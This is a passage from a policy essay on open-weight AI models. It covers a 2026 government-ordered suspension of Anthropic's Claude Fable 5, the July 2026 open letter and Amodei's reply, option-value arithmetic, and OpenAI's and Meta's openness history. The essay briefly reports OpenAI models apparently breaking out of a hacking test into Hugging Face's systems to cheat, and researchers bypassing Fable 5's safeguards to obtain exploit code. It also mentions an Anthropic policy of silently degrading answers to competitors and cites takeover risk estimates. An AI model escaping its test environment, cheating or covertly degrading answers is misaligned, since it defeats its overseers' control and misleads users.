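The ruling is difficult to apply to weights, because nobody writes them by hand for others to read, and no one can find an argument in a list of a trillion numbers. On this view a model is closer to object code, which the ruling left aside. Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that a language model is a model of expressive activity and so has a strong claim to count as "pure speech" and receive the strictest protection. The essay accepts that the point is contestable. Its argument seems to make anything trained on text count as speech, whatever it does, but on the opposing view it is hard to explain why a researcher who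 publishes weights for others to study is not communicating with them.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, treats the question as unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. These could resemble the limits that the Bernstein judges wanted on encryption licensing. Including them would give a government a better chance of defending its system whichever way the courts decided.

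Even if the speech argument won completely, it would protect people who publish weights but would not require Hugging Face to carry them, a cloud company to run them, or the Pentagon to buy products that contain them.

### A surviving file and a model in ordinary use

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright US ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is probably true for private individuals, because one person with a copy and an internet connection can keep a model in circulation, and the authorities would have to find everyone who did this to stop it.

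Businesses are much easier to find. The House investigation named some of the American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb has built Alibaba's into its customer support, DoorDash has authorised several families of them, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. These companies discussed their choices with congressional committees. Under a ban, Anysphere would have to rebuild its main model on something else, even though the weights would still be intact on its servers.

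Ordinary use of a model can also fade without a ban. A host will stop offering it when too few customers ask for it, and developers of the software that runs models turn to newer designs. Someone with the model file and enough skill can still get the model working, but a hospital that relied on a host has to switch to another host or model.

So permanence protects a hobbyist or a dissident with suitable hardware much better than it protects a company. A firm that adopted Kimi K3 to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic would still have the weights after a commercial ban, but could not lawfully use them. Axios reported in July 2026 that powerful American alternatives to the Chinese open models were limited at best, so the firm might well end up with one of the two suppliers it had tried to avoid.

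## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a closed model switched off by government order

In June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Open weights are supposed to protect against this kind of event. This case was mild, because the government withdrew its order after eighteen days and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. But it is well documented, and comparing the models on sale that week shows fairly precisely what customers could have used instead.

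### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparently dangerous requests, particularly those about hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

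The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. That evening, the programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 pm. At 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, he got an error message telling him to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

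On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed off. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

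### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter said military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said no other department had reviewed the letter and none needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

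Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading companies. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute with a transparent and fair process. The company later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on the day of the order.

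Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, the order withheld something that any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded. The result does not fully address the government's broader worry that somebody would find a better technique. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and that someone will probably find a method that defeats Fable 5's safeguards across the board.

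Some observers suspected a different motive, since Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" in March. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release" will eventually find a government that believes it.

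Who was right hardly matters to the question of insurance, because a Canadian firm that used Fable 5 lost access to it on 12 June whether the government acted prudently, spitefully or by mistake.

### Why one letter was enough

The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had long held, in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely, without receiving the software itself, is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. At least one customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued.

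None of this kept Fable 5 running. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Daniel Bernstein had waited over a year for his first ruling against the encryption rules. A company that has to decide by the end of the day will usually obey a doubtful order and challenge it later.

The order was also easy to obey, because every request to Fable 5 went through a service that Anthropic could shut off, including requests from people who bought access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, there would have been copies in many countries by 12 June. The same letter could have stopped Anthropic's own service, but it would have had no effect on those copies, and export law generally exempts published material anyway.

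The same control let Anthropic fix the problem. During the suspension it trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and every Fable 5 user got it when the model returned. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8.

Some of the government's influence lasted beyond the eighteen days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to give officials early access to its most capable future models, and that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic does not keep its commitments. The government's process for reviewing new models is officially voluntary, but not entirely so in practice. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't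 follow it.

### What a customer could have used instead

The research firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of office work, programming, scientific reasoning and other areas into an Intelligence Index. It published a new version on 16 June, during the suspension. The table gives the scores of the leading models, including one released that day.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Index score |
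|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | closed, suspended | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | closed | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | 55 |
| GLM-5.2 (released 16 June) | Z.AI | open | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | open | 44 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | open | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | open | 43 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | open | 42 |

On 12 June the best open-weight models were sixteen points behind Fable 5, while Opus 4.8 was only four points behind and customers could use it without a new contract. The advice in the error message was therefore good for most customers. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to build much that depended on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done far more harm.

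Open weights would have mattered more if the order had been broader. If Lutnick had named every Claude model, customers could still have gone to OpenAI, which scored 55. If he had also barred foreigners from every other American company's closed models, many of them would have had to fall back on open models, which scored 44. Epoch AI, which uses a different scale, places the open model Kimi K2.6 between GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). The scores have margins of error of several points, but they suggest that switching to open models would have left foreign customers seven or eight months behind. That delay is a nuisance for most office work, but it could be serious for a bank trying to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker with Mythos-level tools does.

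The open model GLM-5.2 came out four days into the suspension and narrowed the gap to nine points. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it roughly equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The timing was lucky for anyone looking for a substitute that week, and nobody can count on a strong open model arriving so soon after an order.

Some customers could switch more easily than others. A software company whose product sent requests to Fable 5 could redirect them to GLM-5.2 fairly quickly, because eight outside hosts offered it at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). GLM-5.2's licence put few conditions on commercial use, and the model cost about $0.46 per task on the index, against $3.25 for Fable 5. A bank would have needed longer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic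 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that even moving to another Claude model may require a company to check its data-handling rules, promises to customers and regulators' requirements. Pentagon contractors had almost no open alternative among the leading models, because Chinese companies made every open model in the table and the defence act generally rules those out.

Very few customers could have run one of these models themselves. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, far too many for a consumer graphics card. Models small enough to fit on one were much weaker. Cohere's North Mini Code, a programming model with 30 billion weights that came out in the same week as Fable 5, scored about 28 on the version of the index then in use. Most people would have had to rely on a hosting company, which a government could also order to stop. But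 GLM-5.2 had eight hosts, and a single order to Z.AI would not have shut them all down.

The security teams that lost Mythos 5 had the hardest time, since they used it for its hacking ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. It also found that GLM-5.2 would help users develop software exploits, which Fable 5's classifiers try to prevent. Both security teams and criminals might have welcomed that help.

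Some developers moved to open models that month. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's share of traffic fell from about 21% in the week of Fable 5's launch to under 18% at the end of June, while the share of GLM-5.2, an open model, rose from zero to nearly 7%. But GLM-5.2 was new and cheap, so some of these developers would probably have tried it even without the shutdown.

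### OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026

A customer can also lose a model because of a dispute between companies. Cursor, a programming tool, let its users choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI. In June SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia.

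On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since its programming tool, Codex, competes with Cursor.

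OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor was much gentler than the Fable order. Cursor got 76 days' notice, the longest its contract provided for, rather than an afternoon's. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that developers could keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor if they paid OpenAI directly. Cursor lost the right to sell those models as part of its own service, and any contractual claim to OpenAI's next ones.

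Cursor had a fallback in its own flagship model, which was based on Moonshot's weights. OpenAI had no power over that model, and Moonshot couldn't withdraw it even if it came to regard SpaceX as a rival. This is roughly the protection against lock-in that advocates of open weights promise. It worked because Anysphere had the engineers to adapt the model and a business large enough to run it for millions of requests. A smaller toolmaker could have rented a similar model from a host but would have had less chance of improving it.

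Cursor's own models were not a full replacement for OpenAI's. Users who chose OpenAI's models presumably had reasons, and GPT-5.5 scored about seven points higher on Epoch AI's scale than Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring Moonshot model there, though Anysphere's further training may have narrowed that gap for programming. Having Moonshot's weights also did not entitle Cursor to Moonshot's next model. Cursor could turn to its new owner, SpaceX, for a successor. Fortune (2026) reports that by June SpaceX was already training a model jointly with Cursor, which takes computing power that few other OpenAI customers had access to.

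## The July 2026 open letter and Anthropic's reply: permanence as protection and as danger

Twenty-five organisations published a letter on 24 July 2026 asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and officials in Washington were discussing a ban on Chinese models. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why. Both sides start from the fact that nobody can withdraw a released model.

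### What the signatories claim

Microsoft organised the letter, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains three arguments about power. Open weights increase competition among clouds, chipmakers and application companies as well as developers, because many organisations can build on the same model. They keep customers from being locked into one provider by giving them control over their data and letting them run a model wherever they need it. They also reduce the number of "single points of failure", which multiply the danger when a few closed models hold the most advanced capabilities. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 the month before was an example of such a failure.

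The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They list this loss of control only as a risk, although it also makes their promise to customers reliable.

They answer the risk by arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

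The letter is about what the government should refrain from doing. None of the signatories promises to release anything, so a company could sign it and still keep its next model closed.

### What the signatories stand to gain

None of the letter's 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories.

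Many of them profit from open models directly. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to whoever trains or runs a model. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host open models for paying customers, and Hugging Face distributes them. DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, would have to replace them after a ban. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, suggests that Nvidia has a subtler motive too, since if many companies train and run models, none of them may be strong enough to develop its own chips. He also criticizes academics like himself, who he says support open models partly because their research depends on them.

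Artzi also raises the problem of who will pay to train open models, which the letter hardly covers. If the Chinese developers did distil American models, part of the supply of open models depends on spending by the closed companies whose business those models undercut.

OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain by self-interest, because both companies sell closed models. Signing had little downside for them, and not signing would have left them open to the criticism that Anthropic got. OpenAI may not have changed its mind, as it is reportedly still lobbying against open weights (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*).

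### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. He writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not improve security, because the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

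His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether the model is open hardly matters to this threat. He says the most dangerous model may be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the army and the security services.

Amodei and advocates of open release both fear entrenched control, but he is worried about a foreign state, while they are mostly worried about a few companies. Open weights offer little protection against such a state, since it can download them too.

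His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their makers did not intend. He does think openness matters here, because developers can hardly safeguard, monitor or withdraw open models.

He wants three measures:

- The United States should stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and crack down on smuggling. He regards this as the most direct way to keep authoritarian states behind.
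- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which in his view cannot put China ahead but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He wants China to take part too, and thinks it might, because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

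On testing, Amodei is closer to his critics than the public quarrel suggested. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary that attacks restrictions on open models, allows for mandatory outside evaluation before release if that proves necessary. They differ on what should happen after a bad result. Amodei wants developers to be required to pass, whereas the commentary proposes that they share the findings and document a considered decision.

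### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Cheap open models threaten its prices, and it accuses Chinese companies of training some of those models on Claude's outputs. Critics including David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused the company of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

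Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and says this was never his goal. But the measures he supports would also help Anthropic. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals, action against distillation protects its outputs, and testing rules are easier for a closed developer to meet because it can add safeguards after release.

Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't refute them. Google and OpenAI have much the same interest, yet they signed the letter. Amodei had set out both fears six months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed. Anthropic's warnings about its own models also helped cause the June shutdown, which probably hurt its sales.

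Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accuses the company of inconsistency because it had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June. The charge is only partly fair, since Anthropic wanted a fairer process for stopping models and never objected to the power to stop them. A customer who lost Fable 5 might reasonably object to both the process and the power.

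The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, which signed the letter, objects to Anthropic's position because of who gets to decide. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He does not think openness at any cost is the remedy, and wants a public research effort with its own large computers, since universities can no longer afford to work at the frontier.

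### Why permanence makes misuse worse

Anthropic could send its June fix for Fable 5 to every user at once. If the weights had been public, people who wanted to misuse the model would have been less likely than others to install the fix.

A model can also become more dangerous after release as people find better ways to fine-tune it and connect it to new tools, so one that passed its tests in 2026 may be more useful to an attacker in 2028. A closed developer can retest its model as this happens, but an open developer has to anticipate years of such changes before release. Tse and colleagues recommend that open developers set lower thresholds for concern than closed ones, because the same capability in an open model is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody can stop. But they leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes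 it worse than closed release does. Amodei's worry about alignment in open models is therefore less well supported than his worry about misuse.

Kimi K3 gave both sides some evidence. British and American government testers examined it while Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) judged its hacking ability significantly below that of the newest frontier models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in 41 tasks based on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American closed models' safeguards for the comparison, although the public versions have them on. An attacker can therefore choose K3, which is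 weaker but seldom refuses, over a stronger closed model that often does.

The signatories' best evidence on defence came from the same month. During a hacking test, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat. Hugging Face's staff asked a commercial closed model to help analyse the attack, but its safeguards blocked the request. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

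The episode supports the claim that defenders need models they control. It gives less support to the case for permanent release, because a revocable licence to run GLM-5.2 would have worked just as well that week. It also shows an advantage of closed models, since Hugging Face knew which company to hold responsible and that company could stop its models. Nobody could stop a copy on an unknown attacker's server.

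Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when governments hurry. In software, a defender can at least use the same model to find a flaw and patch it. The signatories' claim about defence is therefore more plausible for hacking, where all their examples come from, than for disease.

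### Does withholding keep options open?

According to this argument, it is better to wait while the dangers remain uncertain, because a developer can open a model later but cannot close it again. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice option value.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer has a strong new model. There is an 80% chance that it is harmless enough, in which case open release would bring the rest of the world benefits worth 100. There is a 20% chance that it would help people commit mass murder, in which case open release would do harm worth 300. Releasing it now is worth

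0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

Suppose instead that the developer waits a year, during which tests reveal which kind of model it is, and then releases it only if it is harmless. The delay reduces the benefits from 100 to 90, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 90 = 72.

The option value is the difference, 52. Release is worthwhile on average, but waiting is much better because it avoids the bad case and gives up little.

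The calculation assumes that the developer will release the model if the tests go well. The developer might not, because by then it may have found that the closed version sells well, or have a new owner, or be under a government order. If the chance of a later release is *r*, waiting is worth only 72 × *r*, so immediate release is better when *r* is below about 28%.

It also assumes that the world stays much the same during the year. Suppose that while everyone waits there is a chance *e* that a few companies or a government gain entrenched control. They would have no reason to release the model, so its benefits disappear, and their control does further harm worth 200. Suppose too that an immediate release would prevent a share *s* of that harm, and that people would enjoy the model's ordinary benefits either way. Then

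- waiting is worth 72 × *r* × (1 − *e*) − 200 × *e*;
- releasing now is worth 20 − 200 × *e* × (1 − *s*).

The table shows how large *e* has to be before releasing now is the better choice.

| Chance of later release if the model is harmless (*r*) | Release now would prevent all the harm from entrenched control (*s* = 1) | Release now would prevent a quarter of it (*s* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 19% | 43% |
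| Even | 7% | 19% |

If a later release is certain and open weights are only a modest defence, immediate release is justified only when the chance of entrenchment within the year is close to 50%. That threshold falls to 7% if a later release has only a 50% chance of happening and open weights are a complete defence. So the objection that withholding keeps options open is right only if one trusts whoever would decide on the later release.

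The right-hand column seems more realistic for a single release, because the dominant actor would have the weights too. Advocates of open release tend to argue about how likely entrenchment is and assume that open weights would prevent it. The result is also sensitive to how much harm a dangerous model would do. If that harm is worth 1,000 instead of 300, the 19% in the table becomes 71%.

The example overstates the case for waiting in one respect, because a year of tests rarely resolves the developer's doubts. The developer would probably have similar doubts about a stronger model the next year, and after a series of sensible one-year delays it might never have released anything.

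It also treats one developer's choice as decisive. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model next month, withholding the first model will have prevented no misuse, and releasing it will have added little protection against monopoly. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* notes that there is "no single kill switch" for the models already on Hugging Face. Most of those are far from the frontier, though, and a developer can still shut off a new frontier model until it publishes the weights.

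### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers models that can significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to make biological weapons. He estimates that openly releasing such models would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody released them openly and closed models had good safeguards.

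Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks such open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". He does not spell out how he reaches 100,000 deaths a year. A 0.1% rise gives 30,000, so 100,000 requires a rise of about 0.33% or some allowance for worse pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion, and he doubts that openness brings ordinary economic benefits that large.

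Even so, he thinks the benefits probably outweigh the costs. He puts the chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people. Researchers outside the big companies can freely retrain open models and study their internal workings, which could help them prevent such a takeover. Open models make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks also reduces the risk that a small group will use AI to stage a coup.

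With a world population of about eight billion, 20% is 1.6 billion deaths. Open models would make up for a year of his estimated 100,000 deaths if they reduced the 1.6 billion by one part in 16,000. This explains how he can accept so many deaths, and why his conclusion depends heavily on his estimate of the danger of takeover. Someone who thinks that danger is a hundred times smaller would need a reduction of one part in 160, which is a lot to expect from some extra outside research.

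Greenblatt acknowledges that the number of deaths depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and that a few well-publicised attacks could inspire more. He calls the benefit "pretty uncertain" and describes open release at this level as "a large tax in blood". He would not campaign for it, but he also thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against it.

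Some readers challenged his figures. One noted that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which would become dangerous later. This reader argued that the world could therefore get most of the research benefit without the largest releases. Another pointed out that terrorists have long had cheap ways to cause huge damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but thought his low probabilities required only a few slightly competent attempts.

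He treats permanence almost entirely as a drawback, and his argument gives little support to it as a safeguard. The research benefits of open release come from access, and he says they would shrink substantially if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access could end after five years and still serve its purpose.

He also sets limits that matter more now than when he wrote. He expects open release to be harmful overall once models speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Many of the people building these models evidently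 think something like his threshold is close, though the petition does not prove that models have crossed it.

### Evidence that could change minds

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and AI Frontiers also says that restrictions need strong evidence. Controlled trials could provide some of that evidence without anyone getting hurt. If amateurs with an open model got much further with realistic but harmless laboratory work than amateurs with only a search engine, the claim that current models add little would be hard to defend. An actual attack would be more persuasive, but people could still use the model that had helped the attacker.

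Amodei's side should change its mind if safeguards could withstand a hostile owner's attempts to remove them. Developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or try to make a model "unlearn" it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls these methods promising but warns that critics have found them either easy to bypass or damaging to useful abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules. Greenblatt guesses that filtering out virology data might cut the risk by half or two-thirds.

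Defences outside the model may do more. To make a virus from scratch, an amateur usually has to order DNA from a company. Greenblatt thinks strict screening of orders and customers could remove most of the risk at the level of model capability he considers, though not once models help experts design new weapons. If governments required such screening everywhere, the case against releasing this generation of models would be much weaker.

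Evidence about concentrated power is harder to get because a monopoly that open models had prevented would leave nothing to observe. A pandemic would be visible, though it might take years to prove that an open model had contributed to it. A useful test of whether open models protect against monopoly would be a company or government that tried for years to shut out its rivals while they held on with open models. The June shutdown was far too short to be one.

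## OpenAI and Meta: promises of openness that did not bind the next model

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter asked for the freedom to publish weights but made no promise to do so. OpenAI and Meta have both gone further in the past. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to spread AI widely, but by 2020 the company was selling access to a language model without releasing its weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta had sound business reasons to keep publishing its models, but in April 2026 Meta launched a closed one. People who had downloaded earlier models from either company could keep using them, but neither company was obliged to release the weights of its next model.

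### OpenAI from 2015 to gpt-oss

OpenAI started as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders also wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quoted this wording on the day of the announcement. The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", which makes the promise look firmer than it did then. Some reporters still took it as a firm promise at the time. Higginbotham (2015) wrote that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

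The founders were more guarded in private. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, three days before it was made. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short run because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued it, to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source the most advanced AI.

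The work also turned out to cost far more than donors would give. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would take billions of dollars a year. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Its founders had said it could put humanity first because it was free from financial obligations. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, whose investors expected a return.

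OpenAI's public wording also shifted. Its founders had spoken of spreading AI itself, but an early mission page, from when the company had 60 staff, promised to spread AGI's "benefits" as widely and evenly as possible. A company can spread a model's benefits while keeping the model to itself. In its 2024 post, OpenAI pointed to the free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. But those people depend on OpenAI just as Claude Fable 5's customers depended on Anthropic.

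OpenAI released less with each major language model from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then published it. It offered GPT-3 (2020) only through a paid interface, saying that the revenue would fund research and that it could cut off users who abused the model. With GPT-4 (2023) it withheld even the model's size, citing competition as well as safety. It published the weights of some specialised models, such as the speech-transcription model Whisper, but released no open-weight language model for almost six years after GPT-2.

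The success of DeepSeek's open R1 model in January 2025 put pressure on this policy. That month Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and changing course was not the top priority. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests because nobody could take the weights back once they were out. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed. In April 2026 Bender wrote in *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* that nobody knew whether OpenAI would release another open model.

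### Zuckerberg's essay of July 2024

Meta's commitment looked more solid because Zuckerberg tied it to the company's own interests. He published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight family whose largest model had 405 billion weights. He compared closed AI to the proprietary versions of Unix, which lost out to the free operating system Linux.

Zuckerberg claimed that organisations need protection from lock-in, and that open models would keep a small number of companies from concentrating power. He spoke from experience about lock-in, since Apple controls what Meta's apps may do on iPhones. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI* reports that he gave this as a major reason for his position.

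He also explained why Meta could release its models openly. Selling access to models was not its business, so giving them away cost it no revenue. Competition was so intense that publishing any one model gave away little advantage. Llama could become the industry standard only if Meta kept it open "generation after generation". This was the closest he came to promising that later models would be open.

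All of these statements described Meta's circumstances in 2024, which could change. Forbes Ukraine's *Meta може відмовитися від відкритого коду для ШІ-моделей*, relaying the New York Times, reports that Zuckerberg also said on a 2024 podcast that supporting open source did not mean opening every product.

### Why a company might invite competitors

Zuckerberg's point about lock-in matches the problem that Farrell and Gallini analysed, in which customers may hold back from buying a monopolist's product unless the monopolist commits to facing competition later. Engineers call the competing supplier a second source.

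In an example with invented numbers, a hospital group wants to build a records system on a new AI model, which it would use for two years. The model is worth $60,000 a year to the group and costs the developer $10,000 a year to run. The group must first spend $80,000 on software and training that are useless with any other model.

The project is worth doing because two years of use are worth $120,000 and the setup and running costs come to $100,000, which leaves $20,000 for the two sides to share. But once the group has spent its $80,000, it will pay up to $60,000 for the second year. It can see that the developer will charge that much, so it expects to gain nothing in year two. Year one alone is worth less than the setup cost, so the group would refuse the model even if the first year were free, and the developer would lose the sale.

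Now suppose the developer binds itself to publish the weights after a year. Hosts will compete to run the model, and the price in year two will fall to about its cost of $10,000. The group can then expect to gain $50,000 in year two, so it will pay up to

60,000 − 80,000 + 50,000 = $30,000

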